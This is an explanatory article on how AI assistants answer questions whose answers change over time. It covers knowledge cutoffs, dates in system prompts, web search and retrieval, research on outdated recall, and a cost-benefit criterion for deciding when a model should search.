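# Searching or remembering: how AI models answer questions whose answers change, and what they should say when a search finds nothing

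## How assistants answer from memory and from search

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can answer a factual question from memory, using what its language model learned in training, or it can search, usually on the web, and answer from the pages it finds. Memory is quick and works without a connection, but the training data ends on some date. A search can find newer information, provided it returns the right page. The choice hardly matters for the boiling point of water, but it matters a good deal when the answer may have changed since training. Answers about AI itself change often, since a company can replace its best model twice in six months.

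### What training leaves in the weights

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A training program then adjusts the weights very slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. It normally does this by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. For example, suppose a sentence begins "Riemann stated his hypothesis in the year", and the year is a single token. If the network gives "1859" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. After training on enough articles that contain the date, the network may give it a probability of 0.9, which reduces the penalty to about 0.1.

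Training leaves the fact as a tendency, spread across many weights, to continue sentences about Riemann with the right year, rather than as a separate entry. Recalled knowledge (research papers mostly say "parametric knowledge") is whatever a model can state from its weights without looking anything up. It comes without a source or a date. For example, a model can recall that a problem is unsolved, but its weights contain nothing like an encyclopaedia article's revision history to show when that was last true.

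### Why the knowledge stops, and when

The developer of a model gathers and filters text, trains a network on it, trains the result further to behave as an assistant, tests it and then releases it. Training needs a finished collection of text, so the developer stops adding new text long before release. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. The weights do not change after release, even when users talk to the model, so a model released in the summer still answers from the same weights in December.

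The time between a model's cutoff and its release varies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, more than four months later. The page for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, about two months later. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was about six months. The software directory TrustList lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026 in its entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and OpenAI released the model's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with the model on 17 November.

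The dates for the other models below come from Anthropic's *Models overview* (for the current Claude models), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Age of that knowledge on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | just over 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 6½ months |
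| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | 8 months, or 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 10 months |

As the Gemini row shows, a model's knowledge can end at different dates for different subjects. Google DeepMind warns users that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 on some subjects but is newer on others. Anthropic lists two dates for each model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", which are the same for Fable 5.1 but can differ. The last weeks before any cutoff tend to be thinly covered, because people keep writing about an event for months or years after it happens.

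These gaps also widen over time, because people keep using a model long after its release. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, when its knowledge will be over 16 months old. Small, cheap models can be out of date even when they are the newest of their kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still Anthropic's current small model at the start of September 2026, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives its cutoff as July 2025.

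### Today's date

A model needs the current date to work out how old its knowledge is. The computer running the model has a clock, but the model works only from its weights and its input, so the date has to be in the input. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a slot that software fills with the current date and time. It gives the cutoff as the end of June 2026 and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone on the date in the slot. If that date is the end of November 2026, for example, the model can infer that it is missing five months of news. Without the current date it can only guess, and a guess based on training text tends to be too early.

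A system prompt can also include news. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about export controls and a suspension, both later than the model's training data. According to the passage, the model knows of these events "only from this notice" and should look for newer information when it can search. Such notices work for a handful of events that a developer expects users to ask about, but they go out of date. The Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September describes that model as the most advanced Claude on general release, which stopped being true when Fable 5.2 appeared.

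### One search, step by step

Assistants can use search for questions they can't answer from memory. On its help page for developers, OpenAI recommends search as a way to close the gap between a model's training cutoff and current events. It also says that search tools effectively give models "real-time awareness", which is generous, since a search tool only gives a model access to current pages, and only if the model calls it.

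The developer documentation for Anthropic's web search tool describes the sequence, with a worked example about Claude Shannon's birth date.

The model's input includes a description of a web search tool alongside the user's question. The model can either answer directly or produce a structured request for a search. It "decides to search" only in the sense that a search request is the more probable continuation, given the question and the instructions. In the example, the model first writes that it will look up when Shannon was born, then writes the query "claude shannon birth date". Because the model words the query itself, a bad choice of words can spoil both the search results and the answer.

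Anthropic's software, not the model, runs the query and adds the results to the model's input. Each result has an address, a title, the content of the page and the date the site was last updated, which is 30 April 2025 in the example. For a question whose answer changes, that date may be the most useful item in the result.

Next, the retrieved text is added to the model's input alongside the question. The model then samples its answer from P(answer | question, passages) instead of P(answer | question), which it uses when answering from memory. The passages can therefore outweigh what the model recalls, but this isn't guaranteed. The search doesn't change the model's weights, so the results can inform later turns in the same conversation, but a new conversation starts without them.

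The model then either answers or searches again. A second query may be narrower than the first, or follow up on a name found in the first results. Developers can cap the number of searches (Anthropic's sample code allows five), restrict them to certain websites, or block others. The assistant may also be able to open the whole page when a result looks promising. Anthropic's user help page *Enabling and using web search* describes a "web fetch" function that does this for addresses the user supplies.

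The final answer comes with citations. In the example, the model answers that Shannon was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a link to Wikipedia with a quotation of at most 150 characters. The quotation contains the date but not the town, so a reader would have to open the page to check where he was born.

The general name for this arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation. A system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The documents can come from the web or from other sources, such as a company's own files. The simplest versions retrieve documents for every question, even when the question doesn't need them. The search loop just described is more flexible because the model chooses whether to retrieve documents and how often.

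Grounding means tying the claims in an answer to such documents. Anthropic uses the word this way when it describes search as a means to "inform and ground" answers with live web content. The claims in a search-grounded answer rest on pages retrieved for that question. An answer can follow a page faithfully and still be false if the page is wrong or out of date.

When search is off, an assistant answers from memory. On Claude's team and business accounts, an owner has to enable search, and individual users can turn it off for any chat. The same assistant may therefore answer one person from the web and another from memory.

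### Three questions

Suppose that on 6 December 2026 a user puts three questions to a model with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026.

*When did Riemann first state his hypothesis?* He stated it in 1859, and that date will not change. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line.

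*Has anyone proved it?* Yes, but only just. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without an error. A day later came the statement that a search ought to find, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certifies the proof as correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The certificate rests on four checks:

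- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separate proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

This is the most deceptive of the three questions. Nothing in its wording suggests that the answer might be recent, and for 167 years the answer was no. A model with a June cutoff was trained on a very large number of documents that give that answer, and no credible ones that answer yes.

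In early December 2026, the answer to "Which public AI model is the strongest?" is Claude Fable 5.2. It ranks first in the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, where it scores 74.2% with tools and the runner-up scores 67.7%. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the ranking depends on the test. A different model comes first on one of the table's scores for office-type work. The answer can also change quickly. The software release tracker endoflife.date lists four models from one company in seven weeks: GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November.

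### How an answer can turn out

The date 1859 is the easy case because the model gets it right from memory. A search would only confirm the date and add a link.

On the other two questions the model's memory is outdated. It would answer that the Riemann hypothesis remains open, and it might name Claude Fable 5, released three weeks before the model's cutoff, as the strongest model. Both answers were reasonable in June. The model would probably also state them in the same fluent, confident prose as the correct date, so a user could not tell from the tone which of the three answers to doubt.

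A search can correct this. If it finds the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, the model can answer that a proof exists, say when it appeared and link to the people who checked it.

But search can also mislead it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a post about a failed attempt to resolve the hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude, which did raise the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The post says that "no one has yet been able to prove or disprove" the hypothesis. It is detailed, comes from a knowledgeable source, and is two months newer than the model's cutoff, so a model that only checked whether the page was more recent than its own memory would accept it. The model would then wrongly answer "no" and cite the post as support. Search could also mislead a model on the third question, because an older copy of Anthropic's *Models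 overview* is almost identical to the current one but recommends Fable 5.1 for the hardest work instead of Fable 5.2.

Finally, the search may fail because the query matches nothing, the tool breaks down, or the pages returned are irrelevant. The model must still respond, with only its June memory to draw on. It can give a dated answer, which states what it remembers and the date up to which that is known to hold, such as "As of June 2026, nobody had proved the hypothesis." It can abstain, declining to answer because it lacks support for an answer. Anthropic asks for something like this in the Fable 5.1 prompt, which tells the model to say it does not know when it has no real basis for a fact. Or it can fabricate, stating as a finding something that neither the search nor reliable memory supplied.

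## Why recalled knowledge goes out of date

Suppose a company replaces its chief executive, and a model asked who runs the company names the predecessor. The change may have come after the model's training data ended. Or the training data may have included a few articles about the change but thousands of older ones naming the predecessor, making the old name the more probable answer. Or the model may have learned, correctly, that the predecessor would leave in September 2026, but still name her in December because it underestimates how much time has passed.

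The user sees the same wrong name whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the new fact is missing from the model's weights, only new text can supply it. If the fact is there but the model is more likely to produce an older one, rewording the question may retrieve it. If the model has the wrong current date, putting the date in the prompt should help, though less than one might expect.

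### Facts the model never learned

A model's knowledge has gaps well before its training data ends. Anthropic defines a model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, although the training data ran to July. Anthropic therefore treats the model's knowledge of those last five months as less extensive and reliable.

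A model can know little about events from just before its training text was collected, because most of the writing about an event appears later. If, for illustration, pages mentioning an event appeared at a steady rate for two years, a developer who collected text one month after the event would get about 4% of them, and one who waited a year would get half. Real coverage is less even and may be heavy in the first week. But encyclopaedia entries, textbooks and passing mentions come later, and training on each would have adjusted the model's weights a little further towards the new fact.

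Old text causes a larger and less obvious gap. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They measured each model's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity is e raised to the average training penalty per token, so it is lower when the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

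Three of the models (Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J) were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Their effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama's effective cutoff was mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A new crawl picks up many old pages, including out-of-date copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates before training, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. As a result, the data can contain many copies of an old version and only one of the newest.

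The makers of the Pile deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A Pythia model trained on the Pile without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. How often a version of a text appears in the training data evidently matters as much as whether it appears at all.

These models are old now, but later models show the same pattern. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on five later models whose training data ended in December 2023. All five best matched Wikipedia versions from between 2018 and 2020. This is indirect evidence about how models answer questions, because a model can be familiar with an article's old wording and still give the updated fact when asked.

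Stated cutoffs can also be too early. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may know about events up to a few months after the stated date. That date may describe only the main stage of training, and the examples of users' preferences that developers collect later may add slightly newer information. A model can therefore recall one event from after its stated cutoff and miss another from a year before it.

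### When the older fact wins

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied facts that a model has learned but does not give by default. They call this parametric temporal conflict. Let q be a question and c a temporal cue, such as "As of 2024". A model is in conflict over q if both of these hold:

P(old answer | q) > P(new answer | q)

P(new answer | q, c) ≫ P(old answer | q, c)

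The outdated answer is more likely than the newer one when the question has no date, but much less likely when it includes one.

They tested this on 8,746 handovers of office between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. The four models were Qwen 2.5 in two sizes (1.5 and 7 billion weights), Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B. All four are small, have public weights and had not been trained to act as assistants. For each handover, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two names, averaged per token so that longer names did not score lower just because of their length.

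A model might rank the new name first by luck. To show that it had learned the name, the researchers kept a handover only if the model, given the date, assigned the new name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or about 5% probability per token. This filter kept 28% of the handovers for the smallest model and 66% for Llama. Of the remaining handovers, 4% were in conflict for the smallest model and 10% for Llama, with the other two models in between.

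Conflict therefore occurs, but it explains a minority of the outdated answers. When the question gave no date, each model ranked the outdated name above the newer one in 53–54% of all the handovers. For Llama, that is about 4,700 cases, and 596 of them (roughly one in eight) met the definition of a conflict. For the smallest model, 101 cases did, or about one in fifty. In the rest, the model had not learned the newer name, or had learned it too weakly for a dated question to bring it out. A rate of 53–54% is also barely above chance, which suggests that the models did not know either holder of many of these posts well.

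A short prefix such as "In 2024:" usually resolved conflicts, putting the newer name ahead in 61% of them for the smallest model and in 78–81% for the other three. An instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15–42%. This probably matters for people who write prompts, since asking for the latest answer is more natural than adding a date.

The 61–81% rate is high partly because the researchers picked cases in which another dated wording had already produced the newer name. They also chose dates on which they knew the new person held the post, but a user asking about the present has only today's date, which may be later than anything in the training data.

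Hossain and colleagues then looked for the preference inside the models. These models pass each token through 28 or 32 layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers that represents the token. Using a technique called activation patching, they ran a model on the dated question, copied the numbers for the last token at one layer, and pasted them into the same place while the model processed the undated question. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer to the newer name in 72–85% of conflicts, but at the early layers they used for comparison it almost never did.

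The most effective layers were all late ones, and in Llama the most effective was the last. This is less informative than it sounds, because near the end of the network the numbers for the last token already nearly determine the next word, so pasting them in is almost the same as pasting in the answer.

A further experiment is more telling. The researchers averaged the difference that a date made to a layer's numbers, which gave a single direction, Δ. They then added a multiple of it to the numbers h for an undated question:

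h′ = h + αΔ

Here α sets the strength of the push. Across models, the push switched 29–62% of conflicts to the newer name, while a random push of the same size switched 18–31%. The difference was large for the larger Qwen (62% against 18%) and small for Mistral (29% against 24%), so the evidence for a specific "newer fact" direction is much stronger in some models than in others.

None of this has led to a fix yet. A detector built to spot conflicts from a model's internal numbers ranked a real conflict above an ordinary question 47–66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, no intervention reliably produced the newer name. Of the 1,287 handovers that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. The obvious explanation is the large amount of text about the earlier holder, but the researchers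 tested it only indirectly.

### Misjudging the date

The verb tense a model predicts after a date shows roughly what year it treats as the present. After "In 1960 there", the most probable next word is "was", and after "In 2040 there" it is more likely to be "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues moved the year forward until present and future verbs became more probable than past ones. Across 13 models without assistant training, that year was on average ten months away from the end of the training data, and usually before it.

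After the first stage of assistant training, the small model OLMo 2 1B was asked for the current year and gave 2023, the most frequent year in the data for that stage. A model without the date in its prompt will therefore tend to answer as if its training data had just ended.

Developers put the date in the system prompt so that models don't assume an earlier one, and one study tested whether this changes more than the year a model states. It told models that the current year was X, for 351 values of X between 1900 and 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B trained on such prompts stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. Among newer models, Qwen3.5 27B stated the right year every time and shifted its tenses for 53% of the years. Every other model shifted them for fewer than 40%.

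Most of those years are very far from any training data, whereas a real assistant only has to adjust its sense of the current date by months. Verb tense is also only an indirect measure of the reasoning that matters, such as working out that a planned launch has already happened. Still, a model that correctly gives the date as December 2026 might describe a launch planned for that October as upcoming.

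### Fast facts, slow facts and false premises

How much this matters depends on how often the answer changes. *FRESHLLMS* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions sorted by that frequency.

| Class | How often the answer changes | An example, with the answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? (Pembroke Welsh corgis) |
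| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? (Five) |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres, a board game prize, most recently? (Dorfromantik) |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He was not allowed to play) |

In an April 2023 test of models that could not search, GPT-4 was generally the best on fast-changing facts and recent events, but never scored above 15% on them. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, which makes sense because a larger model still can't recall a fact that was missing from its training text. GPT-4 scored low partly because it declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT.

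Those models are no longer in use, but the four classes are still useful. A question can also move from one class to another. Vu and colleagues give the example "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?", which had a false premise when they wrote and would become fast-changing if he remarried. Similarly, "What is the main obstacle to proving the Riemann hypothesis?" was a good question in October 2026 but has had a false premise since 20 November. A model with a June cutoff would probably still try to explain the obstacle.

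### How memory scores on newer facts

A fairer test of ageing compares old and new facts of the same kind. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) takes two copies of Wikidata from different dates and asks about the facts that changed between them. One set of 300 questions covers changes between September and December 2021, which were probably in the tested models' training data. The other covers changes between May and August 2025, after their training data ended. Without search, Qwen 2.5 14B answered 20.9% of the older set correctly and 7.0% of the newer one, while Llama 3.2 3B dropped from 17.0% to 3.3%.

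Not all of that drop is due to missing knowledge. Qwen 2.5 14B's score also fell, from 52.8% to 26.6%, when it used a standard retrieval system. If the two sets were equally hard to look up, retrieval should have closed most of the gap. The newer questions often concern obscure people and things that few pages mention yet, and the researchers accept that the two sets may differ in difficulty. The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the drop doesn't measure the effect of ageing alone.

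In both of these tests a new fact replaces an old one, but an old version of a law, tax code or software document remains the right answer for its own period. For *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025. To answer one, a model has to work out which version was in force on the relevant date.

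In a test of nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best average score from memory was 35.4%. The best average rose to 58.1% when a retrieval system supplied passages, and to 68.5% when the prompt contained the right documents. Questions that gave a starting date and an offset, such as "three years later", produced some of the worst results from memory, with no model scoring above 12.4%.

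Working from memory, the models flagged 79% of statements in which the researchers had altered a date, a value or a document's name, but correctly identified the alteration in only 19%. The 79% overstates how well they detected errors. GPT-5.2 flagged 92% of the altered statements but judged only 59% of all the statements correctly, so it must have flagged many true ones too. Sobhani and colleagues could not tell whether the models had never seen a document or had confused its versions, because developers do not publish their training data.

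### A half-life for facts

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of change matters. Suppose that a kind of fact has a half-life of h months, meaning that half of such facts change within h months, half of the remainder within the next h, and so on. A recalled fact then survives for t months with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

All of Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026, so on 6 December their knowledge is about 5.2 months old. For a fact with a half-life of 10 years, S = 2^(−5.2/120) ≈ 0.97. For one with a half-life of 3 months, S = 2^(−5.2/3) ≈ 0.30. Three months is a reasonable guess for the half-life of a fact such as which model is a company's latest. Anthropic, for example, replaced Claude Fable 5 after twelve weeks.

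The next table adds a one-year half-life and the ages of two older bodies of knowledge, Claude Fable 5's and the oldest parts of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

| Half-life of the fact | Survives 5.2 months | Survives 10 months | Survives 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.30 | 0.10 | under 0.01 |
| 1 year | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 years | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The effective cutoff lowers these figures. If a model's knowledge of a subject ends a year before the stated cutoff, the 0.74 in the middle row becomes 0.37. The formula also assumes the model had the fact right to begin with. Occasionally it underestimates the model's chance of being right, because an answer can change and change back. As Vu and colleagues point out, *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the most recent winner when they wrote, so a model with 2021 knowledge could have been right by accident.

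A more serious problem is that a model rarely has the correct value of h. Suppose it assigns equal probability to half-lives of 3 months and 10 years. The probability that the fact has survived 5.2 months is then the average of 0.30 and 0.97, or 0.64. Averaging the half-lives first would wrongly give a half-life of about 5 years and a survival probability of 0.94, hiding the even chance that the fact's survival probability is only 0.30.

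The formula also assumes a steady rate of change, but change often comes in bursts. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, would put the chance of a proof in the following year at 1 in 169, which gives "nobody has proved it" about a 99.7% chance of staying true for another 5.2 months. One unlikely event does not refute a probability, but in this case the rate itself had changed, because AI was solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A record going back to 1859 could not reflect that change.

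### How fast facts about AI change

Specialists also misjudged the rate of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

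Todd's clearest example of a fast-moving number is the best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. A model whose knowledge ended in January 2026 would therefore recall a score of around 40%, less than half the true figure eight months later.

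The best score also rose unevenly. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, it was 2.0% until a single OpenAI model, o3, raised it to 24%. A model with a training cutoff just before o3 would have been wrong by a factor of twelve almost at once, while one with a cutoff just after would have stayed roughly right for some time.

Todd's title is a little too sweeping, though. The median forecast in Epoch AI's survey was a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd also lists predictions that held up. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. Facts about AI therefore go out of date at different rates. A model with a January 2026 cutoff would be badly wrong about the best FrontierMath score but probably still right that AI had not had a large effect on GDP. A rule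 for when to search has to distinguish between these questions, even though both are about AI and both sound current.

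## When a question calls for a search

The simplest policies are to search before every answer or never to search. Always searching spends time and money checking settled facts, such as the year Riemann stated his hypothesis (1859), while never searching gives outdated answers to questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained. A better policy requires estimating, before searching, how much a search is likely to help.

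### The criterion

*ToolGate* (2026) treats the decision to call a tool as a value-of-information problem, an idea it takes from Howard (1966). An agent should look for outside evidence only when the expected improvement in its result is greater than the cost. For a factual question, the improvement depends on three probabilities:

- p, the chance that the answer from memory is right
- r, the chance that a search repairs the answer if memory is wrong
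- d, the chance that a search damages the answer if memory is right

Let V be how much more a right answer is worth to the user than a wrong one, and c the cost of a search in time and money. The model should search when

V × [(1 − p)r − pd] > c

V represents the stakes, and d represents the noise that irrelevant or outdated pages add. Since r cannot exceed 1, the gain cannot exceed 1 − p, so a model that is almost certainly right can gain almost nothing by searching. Wu, Lee and colleagues make the same point about tools in general in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026). They separate need (whether the model falls short without the tool), utility (how much the tool changes the result) and affordability (whether the change is worth the cost). Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility is harder to predict because it also depends on what the tool returns.

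*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) instead treats the penalty for searching as a discount on the answer's value. Its rule is to retrieve when γ × (accuracy after retrieval) is at least the accuracy of answering directly, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If a delay takes 5% off an answer's value and retrieval gives a 90% chance of being right, the rule favors retrieval when the chance of being right from memory is 85.5% or less. This version needs no separate V, but it makes the penalty grow with the stakes, even though a search takes the same few seconds for a pub quiz as for a medical question.

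High stakes can justify a search even when memory is quite reliable. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, has a rule for children's medicines. If a user says an over-the-counter medicine is for a child, the model should search for the product's label when search is available, and should not give a dose from memory if it can't find the label. Most doses on labels rarely change, so p may be high. But according to the prompt, a small error can seriously harm an infant, which makes V very large.

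### The three questions worked through

The chance that a recalled answer is right today is roughly the chance k that the model had it right at its cutoff, multiplied by the chance S that the answer has not changed since:

p = k × S

The model in this example again has a June 2026 cutoff and answers on 6 December, 5.2 months later. The example assumes that a search repairs 90% of wrong answers (r = 0.9) and damages 1% of right ones (d = 0.01). It also assumes that a right answer is worth 50 searches, so a search is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a right answer by more than 0.02.

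| Question | k | S | p | Gain from a search | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Riemann first state his hypothesis? | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.001 | No |
| Has anyone proved it? | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.002 | No |
| Which public AI model is the strongest? | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.68 | Yes |

For the strongest model, k is only 0.80 because Claude Fable 5 came out three weeks before the cutoff, so little had been written about it by then. S is calculated from a half-life of three months. The gain is so large that a search would be worthwhile even if it took away half the value of a right answer.

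For the proof, S comes from Laplace's rule, and this estimate is too high, so the formula wrongly favors answering from memory. The recalled answer is false, and a search would probably have corrected it. With these values of r and d, a search is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.967, which for this question means whenever the chance of a proof since June is above about 2.3%. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 0.3%. Even the survey of AI researchers that Todd cites, in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind is 2054, implies a half-life of about 30 years and a chance of only 1%. Given how fast AI was solving old problems by June 2026, 2.3% would have been a reasonable estimate.

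Higher stakes strengthen the case for searching a little. If the user is a mathematician about to spend a year on the hypothesis, a right answer might be worth 500 searches instead of 50. A search would then be justified at the survey's 1%, but not quite at Laplace's 0.3%.

The result also depends on d. If searches damaged 10% of right answers instead of 1%, the model should search only when p is below 0.88, and the chance of a proof would have to be above 11%.

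### Should a model search whenever the answer may have changed?

Since S is so hard to estimate, it is tempting to skip the calculation and search whenever an answer might be out of date. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A model cannot tell whether a fact it recalls has changed since its cutoff.
2. If the fact has changed, a search will probably find the new one.
3. If it has not changed, a search does no harm.
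4. A search costs little compared with a wrong answer.

Without searching, a model has no way to know that a particular chief executive left in September, but it can estimate how often each kind of fact changes. For example, it can estimate that chief executives change every few years and that birth dates don't change at all.

Some evidence suggests that models already choose sensibly when to search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models that could search. Every model scored higher for factual accuracy on the prompts it answered from memory than on the ones it used search for. The researchers conclude that models are good at judging when they can do without a search. But they never forced a search on the prompts a model had answered from memory, so those prompts may simply have been easier,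 and the experiment can't show how many of those answers a search would have improved.

A search may not find the current answer, because the newest facts tend to have the fewest pages about them. In LIVESEARCHBENCH, Qwen 2.5 14B scored about half as well on recently changed facts as on older ones, even with a retrieval system. A page can also be newer than the model's memory and still be out of date, like Anthropic's August post about the Riemann hypothesis.

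Premise 3 is false. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that retrieving an outdated document can make a model wrong on a question it answers correctly without the document. Ordinary search results can also make answers worse. Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chats, once without search and once with it. Search improved 44% of the descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of the good ones. A good description had to score at least 0.9 out of 1 for factual accuracy, so it could lose points over a detail without becoming wrong. The 32% is therefore much higher than the d in the formula, which counts only right answers that become wrong.

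With a stronger model, the gains and losses from searching nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same task without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it chose for itself, it searched on 32% of the entities and scored 0.85. Picking the better of the two answers for each entity in hindsight would have given 0.94, with searches on only 39%. Some of that 0.94 is luck, because the model's answers vary from run to run and this method always picks the better one. Even so, choosing the right questions to search on seems to matter more for such a model than searching more often.

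Amani and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four models they compared. This table shows each model's factual accuracy, scored out of 5, on the prompts it chose to search on.

| Model (2026) | Prompts it searched on | Mark with search | Mark on the same prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 |
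| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the most and was the only model whose accuracy fell, by 0.12, although its answers became more complete. An automated judge scored the answers, and its scores were within one point of human markers' scores only 67–77% of the time, so the fall is weak evidence that searching made Claude's answers less accurate. It is better evidence that many of the searches did not improve accuracy.

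Premise 4 is reasonable for a single question, but almost any answer *may* have changed, so the policy means searching nearly every time. The waiting and fees then add up, as do the occasional good answers that a bad page spoils.

The argument works if "may have changed" is replaced with "has more than a certain chance of having changed", where the threshold depends on the stakes. This is the same criterion as before, and it still requires a good estimate of S. The hard case is a question like "Has anyone proved it?" when the answer has changed but the question contains no temporal cue, such as "latest" or a year. The model recalls the old answer confidently and would repeat it if asked again. Developers have three main ways of triggering a search, and this case is difficult for all of them.

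### Written rules

The most direct way to tell a model when to search is to put an instruction in the system prompt, but outsiders can read only some of these instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search on, which probably contain the detailed rules about when to search.

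The published prompts show which questions Anthropic thinks call for a search. Under the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, when a user asks about "current news or events", such as who currently holds an office, the model should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. The model should also give such a warning wherever its knowledge "could be superseded". The user then has to decide whether to turn search on.

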